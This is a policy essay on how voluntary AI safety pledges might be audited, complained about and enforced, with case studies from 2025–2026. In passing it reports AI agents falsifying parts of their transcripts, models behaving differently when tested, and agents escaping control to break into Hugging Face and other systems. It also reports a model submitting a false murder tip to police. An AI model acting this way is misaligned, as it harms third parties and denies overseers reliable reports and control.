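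These arguments support restricting what an auditor publishes more than restricting what it reads. OpenAI let METR's investigators read over a thousand unredacted transcripts but, to protect its intellectual property, limited the published version to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that at least one company had published evidence for every question they asked about model weights, so some disclosure must be compatible with security.

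The harder problem is who decides what counts as a secret. A company that controls the redactions can remove embarrassing facts as well as trade secrets, and readers cannot tell which it removed. METR addressed this by stating at the top of its report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation. A neutral third party would be a stronger safeguard. For example, when unions took two fashion brands to arbitration under the Bangladesh Accord, the arbitrators decided what the public could see.

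Even an auditor with complete access could be misled. Rost notes that recent models can detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour, so a model may look safer in an audit than it is in use. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they handed much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable". Their investigation covered roughly one week of activity at one company, whereas an auditor under the accord would have to judge whether a company's controls work all year.

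## Who may complain about a broken AI pledge, and to whom?

An auditor or anyone else who finds that a developer has broken its pledge still needs someone to act on the finding. None of the joint AI pledges includes a complaint procedure or gives anyone standing, the recognised right to bring a complaint. People have complained anyway, through open letters and published analyses, and the companies have decided for themselves how to answer.

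### Who is owed a promise made to humanity?

Suppose a developer promises the world that it will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases one without testing it. If nobody is hurt, who has the right to object?

On the narrowest view, the developer owes the test only to the other companies that signed the pledge. Contracts usually work this way, and under the Bangladesh Accord only the signatory brands and unions could bring a dispute. But the Accord's unions represented workers who might die in a fire, while the companies that sign AI pledges mainly represent their own shareholders. These companies also have a reason not to complain, since accusing a rival of skipping tests invites questions about their own testing.

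If the developer instead owes the test to everyone affected, then everyone the promise claims to cover may complain. That is more than eight billion people, none of whom could show a particular injury. ICoCA, the private security association, accepts complaints only from or on behalf of people who say a member's conduct harmed them. Under that rule, no one could complain about the skipped test until after a disaster.

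Representatives could also complain on other people's behalf. Some hold public office. Rob Bonta, for example, filed the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI for "the People of the State of California". Others, such as campaign groups, appoint themselves. Both kinds can read technical documents and pay lawyers, which most affected people cannot. But no public office represents all of humanity, so officials speak for only a small part of it, and self-appointed groups have no mandate.

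### Acting for people who cannot impose a penalty

In *Accountability in an unequal world* (2007), the political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein explains why people might need such help. On the standard model, holding someone to account includes penalising them if they fail in their obligations without justification or excuse. Weak people cannot penalise powerful ones, and Rubenstein does not expect inequality to disappear soon. She therefore proposes a second-best form, surrogate accountability, in which a third party acts for people who cannot hold the powerful to account themselves.

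Rubenstein argues that surrogate accountability has some benefits that the standard kind lacks, but is usually inferior to it. With AI, for example, a campaign group in London might press a developer about engineered pandemics on behalf of people in Lagos, who might be more worried about fraudsters using cloned voices. The group has better access to the developer and the press than the people in Lagos do, but those people did not choose its priorities and cannot dismiss it for pursuing the wrong complaint.

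Critics can object that self-appointed watchdogs answer to nobody. Such groups pick their own targets, and may exaggerate because alarming claims attract attention and donations. The objection is weaker when a watchdog alleges something others can check, such as a missing document, because the evidence does not depend on who presents it. It is stronger when a watchdog claims to know what humanity wants, or accepts a settlement on the public's behalf.

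### Sixty-three parliamentarians and a missing safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable AI models of its time, in March 2025. It had signed the Seoul commitments the year before, promising among other things to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments help to assess its models' risks. The campaign group PauseAI compiled a timeline in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*:

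- **25 March:** Anyone can use the model free of charge. Google publishes nothing about safety testing.
- **3 April:** Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no model card, the document describing a model and its tests, because the release is "experimental".
- **9 April:** Google leaves unanswered Fortune magazine's questions about whether Britain's AI Security Institute took part in testing.
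- **16 April:** Google publishes a model card that does not mention outside testers.
- **28 April:** Google adds that it used outside testers, but does not name them.

In July, a member of parliament formally asked the British government for its assessment of Google's compliance, the kind of question a minister has to answer but Google does not. Feryal Clark (2025), the responsible minister, replied in *Google: Artificial Intelligence* that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that the institute was in discussions with the major developers.

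On 29 August, 63 UK parliamentarians signed PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the head of Google DeepMind. They accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked it to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name each model's outside testers and say when they tested it.

Google DeepMind denied the breach, saying that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that Gemini 2.5 had undergone rigorous checks, including by the institute (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). It told TIME that its outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also disclosed that the institute had received the model only after its release.

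The complaint therefore produced information that journalists had failed to get in April, though Google gave it to a magazine and, in its statement, accepted none of the three requests. Whether Google had broken its promise remained a matter of opinion. PauseAI had a good case that Google failed to explain the government's role, but a weaker one about the late model card. The group alleged that Google had broken only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment, because a company can test a model in March and publish the results in April.

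Other developers had done no better. TIME noted that Musk's company xAI had yet to publish any safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, said the group had focused on Google because of its proximity; DeepMind has its headquarters in London. This was a sensible way for a small British group to use its influence, but it meant that the choice of company depended partly on where the complainant was based.

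### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, an American nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made a narrower complaint in September 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May, set out risk tiers in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had committed to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three in every category. OpenAI had to apply more safeguards at higher tiers.

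Midas found no tiers in OpenAI's safety reports for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It alleged that by leaving them out, OpenAI had broken California's law requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. Midas published its analysis, but only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under that law.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. Midas pointed out that the older policy includes no assessment for loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's own agents had just demonstrated by breaking into Hugging Face, so OpenAI's defence does not fill that gap. But Midas had seen only the published reports, and OpenAI may have assigned tiers without publishing them. Someone with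 the right to see OpenAI's internal assessments could have checked this quickly.

OpenAI and Midas had already argued about another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, in February. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that Midas had misread its Preparedness Framework, but acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". In the model's safety report, OpenAI had clarified that it needed extra safeguards only when high cyber risk came with an ability to work independently for long periods. The company believed the model lacked this ability. OpenAI had written the rule, explained its meaning when releasing the model and judged whether the model met it. Its reading may have been correct, but nobody independent had confirmed it.

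### A statement addressed to everyone

In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a much larger group publicly criticized the company in *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Constantin (2026) notes in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the statement's signatories seldom agree about AI. They included safety researchers, supporters of freely available models, and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible.

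The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and has "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They concluded that it "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, separately cited Anthropic's removal in February of its promises to pause unilaterally, and accused the company of lobbying to weaken safety bills.

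An independent judge could examine some of these claims. Anthropic did weaken its pledge, but it announced and defended the change in public, so "quietly" is a poor description. Its best answer to the charge is the argument it made in February, that pausing alone would let less careful developers set the pace. A judge would struggle to decide whether the company is "safe", because the two sides have no agreed standard. A few signatories also have their own commercial interests, including Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

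*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The investors evidently did not see the statement as a reason to stay away, though nobody can know what they would have paid without it. Anthropic announced its training delay twelve days after the statement appeared, but the timing alone does not show that the critics influenced it.

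### The police department that didn't know

These complainants at least knew what they were objecting to. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) recounts that Claude filled in the form, suggesting it might have information about a case.

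The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the tip. They then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. No investigator had wasted time on it, but a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after an innocent person.

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several kinds of misbehaviour and called their impact minimal. The company said it had notified each government agency involved, but it did not name the organisations affected, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Without Anthropic's disclosure, the police might never have discovered where the tip came from. But even the best complaint procedure would not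 have let them complain during those 81 days.

They would also have had trouble identifying a broken promise. Anthropic's safety framework deals with catastrophic risks, and a spam tip is not one. The White House accord promised controls to stop models from hacking into systems, but it came two months after the incident, and in any case Claude had used a form open to the public.

Four nonprofits soon cited the false report, among other incidents, in their own complaint against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). The Philadelphia police are not plaintiffs. The police may well welcome what the nonprofits are seeking, but the nonprofits did not need the department's agreement to cite its experience.

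### Lawmakers' letters

Elected representatives can ask a company questions and set a deadline. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, a group of American lawmakers asked the company for the logs and for answers by 24 August, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). Anthropic replied and promised to work with METR on an independent review. In a follow-up letter, also published by the Office of Rep. Casar, the lawmakers asked again whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, because Anthropic's reply "did not address" that question. Unlike a congressional committee, individual members who write a letter cannot demand documents under threat of penalties.

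### Complaints from staff

Employees may know about a broken promise months before any outsider does, but they can lose their jobs for reporting it. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which former staff risked losing shares if they criticised the company. Koch (2026), who has helped AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that later firings at OpenAI showed the dangers of self-policing. A dismissal does not prove retaliation, but colleagues who cannot tell why someone was dismissed may keep quiet.

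The law protects only some of these staff. Whistleblower laws generally cover reports of illegal conduct or serious danger, so they may not cover reports of a broken voluntary promise. California's AI safety law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer with a different job who notices that a test was skipped may have to rely on weaker protection. An internal channel also works only if managers are willing to act on the warnings they receive.

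### National contact points

A complainant outside the United States has one official cross-border route, which is to complain under the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. These are government recommendations on responsible business, covering matters such as human rights, consumer protection and technology. About 50 governments follow them, and each must run a national contact point, an office that hears complaints about companies. People who have suffered harm can complain, and so can campaign groups and unions. The office decides whether a complaint deserves further examination, offers mediation and publishes the outcome, but it cannot force a company to take part or pay compensation.

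The office would apply the OECD's guidelines rather than the AI pledge, so it would not have been enough for PauseAI to allege that Google broke its Seoul promise. It would have had to argue, for example, that Google misled consumers or failed to take proper steps to identify and reduce harm. The choice of country also matters. Britain's contact point can find that a company fell short of the guidelines, while the one in America, where most of the leading developers are based, has traditionally only mediated and made recommendations.

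No well-known ruling by a contact point concerns a frontier AI pledge. The closest guide is a British case about surveillance software. In 2013 Privacy International and other groups complained that Gamma International had supplied Bahrain with software that the authorities used against activists. Two years later, the contact point publicly criticised the company's human rights policies and poor cooperation, but could not establish whether the company had supplied Bahrain, which was what the complainants most wanted to prove. Someone complaining about an AI developer without access to its records could easily end up in the same position.

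### Rules for an AI complaint body

A better procedure would need the companies' consent, because no existing body has authority over all of them. Companies could consent by adding a clause to a joint pledge, as the brands did in the Bangladesh Accord. Each company would pay a fixed annual fee. Cases would go to panels of three, drawn by lot from a list of qualified people whom companies, governments and civil society groups had approved in advance. A company could object to a panel member with a conflict of interest, but could not otherwise block a case.

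| Subject | Proposed rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Affected people, staff, governments and other signatories may complain. So may campaign groups that disclose their funders and commercial ties. | Nobody may be able to show personal harm from a skipped test |
| Admissible claims | The complaint must identify a promise, the conduct that broke it and a rough date. The body keeps every version of each pledge. | A company can edit a promise and deny that it ever made it |
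| Notice | A company must tell outsiders within 14 days of discovering that its model has interfered with their systems or sent them false information. | People cannot complain about something they don't know happened |
| Evidence | Public documents are enough to open a case. The company must then show the panel its relevant records in confidence. If it refuses, the panel may draw conclusions from the refusal. | The company holds most of the proof |
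| Deadlines | The body has 10 days to accept or reject a complaint, the company has 30 days to reply, and the panel has 60 more to decide. | A newer model may replace the disputed one before anyone rules |
| Reprisals | Staff and contractors may complain anonymously. Companies promise not to dismiss, sue or withhold shares from them for complaining in good faith. | Insiders risk their jobs and savings |
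| Publication | The panel publishes its reasons, including when it rejects a complaint, and decides what to redact. | A company could hide embarrassment as a trade secret |
| Remedies | The panel can order a missing report, a correction, a notice to affected people or payment for proven losses. It refers possible crimes and immediate dangers to the authorities. | A finding may do nothing for the person who complained |

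The notice rule would create a separate duty, so the Philadelphia police could complain about a late warning without identifying another broken promise. Anthropic might have followed the rule if it discovered the tip late, and a panel could check when its staff first knew.

Companies would reasonably worry that a rival could file weak complaints to delay them, especially since AI makes it easy to write hundreds. The body could combine duplicates, reject claims that identify no promise and suspend people who repeatedly file in bad faith. It should not halt a release merely because someone has complained. A panel would also need security-cleared members for complaints about biological weapons or cyberattacks, and there are few such people who have never worked for a developer.

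### How the Gemini complaint would have gone

If this body had existed and PauseAI had complained on 10 April 2025, the day after Google left Fortune's questions unanswered, the body would have accepted or rejected the complaint by 20 April. Google's reply would have been due by 20 May, and the panel's decision by 19 July.

The panel would first have had to decide whether an "experimental" model counted as deployed. Google had offered this one to its hundreds of millions of free users, so the label should not have excused it. The Seoul commitments set no deadline for disclosing the role of outside testers. They make an exception for risky or commercially sensitive details, but Google would have had trouble using it to withhold names it later gave to a magazine. The panel could have upheld this claim and ordered Google to add the names and testing dates to the model card about six weeks before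 TIME published some of the names.

The claim about late publication would probably have failed. Google had promised to assess the model before deployment, and said it had done so. The panel could have checked the internal test records and cleared Google on that point if they confirmed this. Google also had not clearly broken a promise by giving the model to the AI Security Institute only after release, because it had promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". The panel could have recommended that the signatories set a deadline for safety reports, but it could not have added one to the pledge itself.

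An independent finding would have upheld only part of PauseAI's complaint and supported part of Google's defence. PauseAI could then have filed a similar complaint about Grok 4, because xAI had signed the same commitments, even though xAI was based far from London.

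## When can courts and regulators enforce a voluntary AI pledge?

A complaint body set up by pledge could act only against companies that had agreed to it. A court does not need a company's agreement, but it can enforce only legal duties, and a promise to the public seldom creates one. Contract law normally requires an exchange between identifiable parties, and nobody gave Google or OpenAI anything in return for signing the Seoul commitments. Anyone who wants a court to enforce a pledge therefore needs another law that gives it legal consequences.

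| Route | Who may act | What they must prove | Remedy | Territorial limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in California, private plaintiffs who have lost money or property | A statement was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them | Orders to stop, refunds and, in state cases, civil penalties | The deception must have a real link to the state or country whose law applies |
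| Laws on safety frameworks | California's attorney general, or the European Commission | The developer did not publish or follow its framework, or did not control its risks | Fines and, in the EU, removal of a model from the market | Developers within California's reach, or models offered in the EU |
| Charity law and conditions on corporate form | State attorneys general, and some shareholders | Directors abandoned the organisation's mission or broke an agreed condition | Court orders, new directors or the return of assets | Organisations that are chartered or hold assets in the state |
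| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | The company misled investors about an important fact, in some cases deliberately | Damages and penalties | Mainly shares bought or traded in the United States |

A developer might promise to test whether its model could help make biological weapons, then skip the test. The FTC could call the promise deceptive if it was likely to influence customers. California's attorney general could sue if the test was part of the developer's published framework. Investors could sue if the share price fell when the skipped test became public. Charity law would matter only if a nonprofit controlled the developer.

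The two government agencies could act before anyone made a weapon. But a woman in Lagos who was less safe than the developer had claimed could not bring any of these cases herself unless she had paid for the product or owned shares.

### Nike's letters and Walmart's contracts

Two American cases about foreign factories show how much depends on who sues and what exactly the company said.

In the late 1990s, Nike answered criticism of its suppliers with press releases and with letters to newspapers and university athletics directors. It wrote that the Asian workers who made its shoes earned, on average, double the local minimum wage, and that their factories obeyed local safety laws. Marc Kasky, an activist in San Francisco, sued in 1998 under California's Unfair Competition Law, alleging that these statements were false. He did not claim that they had harmed him personally.

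Nike argued that the right to free speech protected its statements in a public debate. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the statements were commercial speech because Nike had made factual claims about its own business to potential customers. A state may punish commercial speech if it is misleading. The US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. In 2003 Nike settled for $1.5 million, which went to a labour monitoring group, so no court ruled on whether Nike had told the truth.

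*Kasky* helps anyone trying to enforce a global pledge, because California could police claims about factories thousands of miles away. But the company's words have to be specific enough to be false, such as "an outside team tested this model." A statement like "we want AI to benefit everyone" is hardly specific enough. A promise about the future is harder to challenge, because the plaintiff would normally have to show that the company never meant to keep it or continued to repeat it after abandoning it.

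The law also protected Californian shoppers rather than Asian workers, who could gain only indirectly. Kasky could not bring the same case today, because in 2004 California's voters limited private lawsuits under this law to people who had lost money or property.

In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers who made goods for Walmart's suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued the company. Walmart's contracts required those suppliers to follow a code on pay and conditions, and the workers argued that Walmart had promised to monitor the factories for their benefit. The appeals court found that the contracts gave Walmart a right to inspect the factories but no duty to do so, and that the suppliers, not Walmart, had promised to follow the code. The court also held that Walmart had too little control over the factories to owe their workers a duty of care.

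People who rely on an AI pledge are in a weaker position than those workers because they have no contract to point to. The ruling also favors companies that draft carefully. A developer that says it "may" use certain safeguards, as xAI did, has reserved a right much as Walmart did.

But the part of the ruling about control helps AI developers less than it helped Walmart, because Walmart bought from independent factories, while a developer trains and runs its own models. If an AI agent damages someone's computers, they can sue over the damage even if the developer never made a pledge. Duball notes that a class action over the Hugging Face break-in accuses OpenAI of violating a California computer fraud law.

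The FTC can bring a deception case without finding a customer who lost money. It can also act for victims abroad if important parts of the deception took place in the United States. For a first offence, though, it can usually only order a company to change its behaviour, and the company faces fines if it disobeys. In October 2026 the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of OpenAI.

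### California's duty to follow one's own framework

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, removes much of the doubt about whether a safety framework is binding. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

- publish a framework covering ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased models;
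- follow that framework and review it at least once a year;
- publish any important change to it within 30 days, with a justification;
- summarise their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators by the time they release a new model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

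A large developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models or about whether it is following its framework. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This exemption covers only statements, so a developer that honestly believed it had run a test could still be penalised for not running it.

Only the attorney general can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Lawmakers reduced this maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception during drafting, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Even for the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Unless a court finds many violations, the fine alone is unlikely to outweigh the profit from releasing a model early.

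The law regulates what a framework must discuss much more than how strict it must be. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan and Forlini. A developer must explain its approach to danger thresholds, for example, but it can set them high. Editing a framework quietly is now risky, but a developer can still weaken it openly, as Anthropic did, if it publishes the new version and a justification. The law does not specify what counts as a sufficient justification.

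The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI's missing risk tiers shows how the law can require more than a voluntary pledge. OpenAI might keep its promise by assigning tiers without publishing them, but that may not satisfy Senate Bill 53, which requires a developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic risk assessments its framework calls for, along with the results.

California's AI safety law was less useful after the Hugging Face break-in, because it generally counts an event as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if a catastrophe occurs, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this gap a mistake.

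The definition of catastrophe does not require the victims to be in California, so the attorney general could in principle penalise a developer for neglecting a promised safeguard against an attack in Lagos. But he would have to choose to act, and the law does not apply where federal law overrides it. It would also be hard to enforce the law against a developer with no business or staff in California.

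New York and Illinois have followed with laws that also cover safety frameworks and incident reports (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen Senate Bill 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The company called for independent audits and shutdown controls. In November, California's governor announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such standards could fix the law's main weakness by setting a minimum that applies whatever a developer writes in its own framework.

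### What signing the EU's code changes

The European Union has gone further towards setting a minimum standard. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic" risks since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can do this. Developers that follow its safety and security chapter write a framework with defined risk tiers, submit it to the European Commission's AI Office and report on each model they bring to market.

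The duty to reduce systemic risks comes from the Act, so it applies both to Google, which signed the code, and to Meta, which refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the law, and the Commission concentrates on checking whether it keeps to the code. A developer that has not signed must demonstrate compliance another way and can expect more questions. The code therefore gives companies a reason to make a detailed promise, because refusing does not free them from the law.

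OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses the same four risk categories as the European code, so the code seems to have shaped commitments that California's attorney general can enforce.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and order a developer to withdraw it from the EU market. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply, so four months is too short to judge how strictly it will use these powers.

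The Act covers foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, and most must appoint a representative there. Clearview's behaviour suggests that a company with nothing to lose in Europe might still ignore a fine. The Act defines systemic risk by its effects on the EU market. People in Brazil or Kenya may benefit if a developer uses the same safeguards everywhere, but the Commission has no duty to protect them.

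### OpenAI's agreement with two attorneys general

Charity law comes closest to treating a mission to benefit humanity as a duty in itself. California's attorney general used it to press ICANN over the sale of .org, and in 2025 his successor, Rob Bonta, used it with Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring. In return for their not opposing the change, OpenAI agreed that:

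- its nonprofit foundation would keep control of the new for-profit company;
- the company's directors would consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when deciding questions of safety and security;
- the foundation's Safety and Security Committee could require safeguards or halt the release of a model;
- within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors would not sit on the company's board;
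- the company would tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes in its governance.

These conditions are much stronger than the White House accord's promise of a board committee, because a public official can go to court if OpenAI breaks them. They also address a weakness in OpenAI's claim that its first duty is to humanity, namely that humanity cannot sue to enforce it. The attorneys general can insist that the directors put the mission first.

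A year later, *OpenAI Report Card* found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He became the second of its eleven directors who did not also sit on the company's board. The other nine have to protect the mission from commercial pressure while also running the business that creates it.

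The critics were harsher about safety, pointing out that OpenAI had closed four safety teams in about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face break-in. They also questioned whether the Safety and Security Committee had the staff and resources that the agreement requires. OpenAI kept its promise on the number of directors, which is easy to check. Closing a team is weaker evidence of a breach, because a company can move the same work elsewhere. Outsiders also cannot see how the committee reaches its decisions.

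Critics can complain to the attorneys general but cannot enforce the agreement themselves. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, asked Bonta in May to revisit the deal in light of evidence from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. *OpenAI Report Card* lists business deals in which OpenAI's leaders had a personal stake, drawing on the same trial. One was a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, signed about two months after the agreement. Charity law has traditionally dealt with such conflicts of interest, but the attorneys general or a court would have to decide whether any of these deals was improper.

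This route would not work for most other developers. No charity controls Google or Meta. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, but only its shareholders, not the people meant to benefit, can sue if its directors neglect the public benefit. In a listed company, shareholders need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less, to sue.

### What investors can enforce

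Investors have stronger rights than the public because securities law treats false statements to them as a wrong in itself. In January 2019 a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed in Brumadinho, Brazil, killing 270 people. Vale's shares also traded in New York, and the SEC accused the company of misleading investors about the safety of its dams, partly through its sustainability reports. Vale settled in 2023 for $55.9 million. An American regulator, acting to protect investors, had thus penalised a company over what it said about a danger to people in Brazil.

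Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 brought it under the same rules. If its offering documents contain a false statement about an important safety practice, people who bought the shares can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, such as in a speech, they generally have to prove intent or recklessness, and they also have to show that they lost money. Courts often dismiss suits over broad statements about a company's values because such statements are too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

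A company can protect itself against claims from investors by disclosing its risks. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", as Duball recounts. If those claims arise, investors who read the warning will find it harder to say that the company misled them. Securities law can therefore make a developer describe a danger honestly without making the developer reduce it. It may even leave people the company has injured worse off, since a fine or a payment to investors reduces the money available to compensate them.

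Investors' interests sometimes match the public's. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to look closely at Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares. But shareholders might prefer that a company break a promise that costs it money, such as a long pause in training.

### The lawsuits of 2026

Three cases filed in 2026 ask state courts to restrain frontier developers. All three contain allegations, which are not findings.

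| Case | Main legal claim | What the plaintiffs want | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI | Misleading safety assurances, unfair business practices and public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, civil penalties, repayment of losses and surrender of profits | Filed on 16 November |
| Four nonprofits v. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unlawful and unfair business practices | A halt to the development and release of new frontier models | Filed on 12 November |
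| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive practices and a product that endangers users | A temporary halt to new models until OpenAI adds safety measures | Suit filed in June, halt requested on 28 September |

MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter in early August telling it to preserve its records of the break-in. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a subpoena served on 29 September, the day OpenAI signed the White House accord. The subpoena was compulsory, unlike the requests that journalists, campaigners and individual lawmakers had sent to AI companies.

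Of the three, the complaint is the closest to an attempt to enforce a pledge. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it was testing dangerous models in secure environments under constant oversight, while ignoring signs that its agents had already escaped. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies. It says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

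The break-in is undisputed, since OpenAI disclosed it and METR investigated it. The court will have to decide whether OpenAI's assurances were misleading, whether it could have foreseen the attack and whether its testing amounts to a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major laboratory had identified (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It also pointed to its published reports and stronger safeguards, and said it had worked constructively with Bonta's office. This response answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge that its earlier assurances were untrue.

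Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The total depends on how the court counts violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, after the trial judge had counted many thousands of separate communications. An old consumer law could therefore cost OpenAI more than the state's new AI law, Senate Bill 53. The complaint's caption cites the consumer and nuisance laws but not Senate Bill 53.

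Swenson reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) that the nonprofits want a judge to stop five companies from developing or deploying new models. The practices they allege are unlawful include work on self-improving AI and artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

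After *Kasky*, California's voters required private plaintiffs, such as the nonprofits, to show that they had lost money or property. The state's supreme court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can qualify by diverting staff time to counter an unlawful practice. Even if the nonprofits meet this requirement, a judge may doubt that a state court should decide whether a whole industry can continue. An order against the five companies would also leave developers in China free to carry on.

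The complaint by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies relies more on executives' warnings than on broken promises. It cites Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly. It also quotes Anthropic's statement to investors that the harm from a catastrophic incident might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. That statement helps protect Anthropic from its shareholders, but the complainants are using it as evidence in their effort to shut down the company's research.

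Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier alleges that OpenAI and Altman put speed ahead of safety and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence, while falsely assuring users that it was safe. In September, the state also asked a court in Highlands County to temporarily bar OpenAI from developing new models (News Service of Florida, *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development*, 2026). The order would last until OpenAI had more safety measures in place (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). Uthmeier argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology.

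If a county judge granted that request, the order would affect ChatGPT users worldwide. Some would welcome a pause and others would lose a tool they rely on, but no one outside Florida can vote for Uthmeier. The same problem arose when one state official intervened in the sale of .org.

### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

These cases could lead lawyers to advise companies to promise less, since a developer that promises constant oversight can be sued when the oversight fails. Making no promise would leave prosecutors with fewer statements to use against it. Nike seems to have drawn this conclusion after losing in the California Supreme Court, when it withheld its next corporate responsibility report from the public. If companies published less about safety, journalists, campaigners and researchers would also find it harder to check them.

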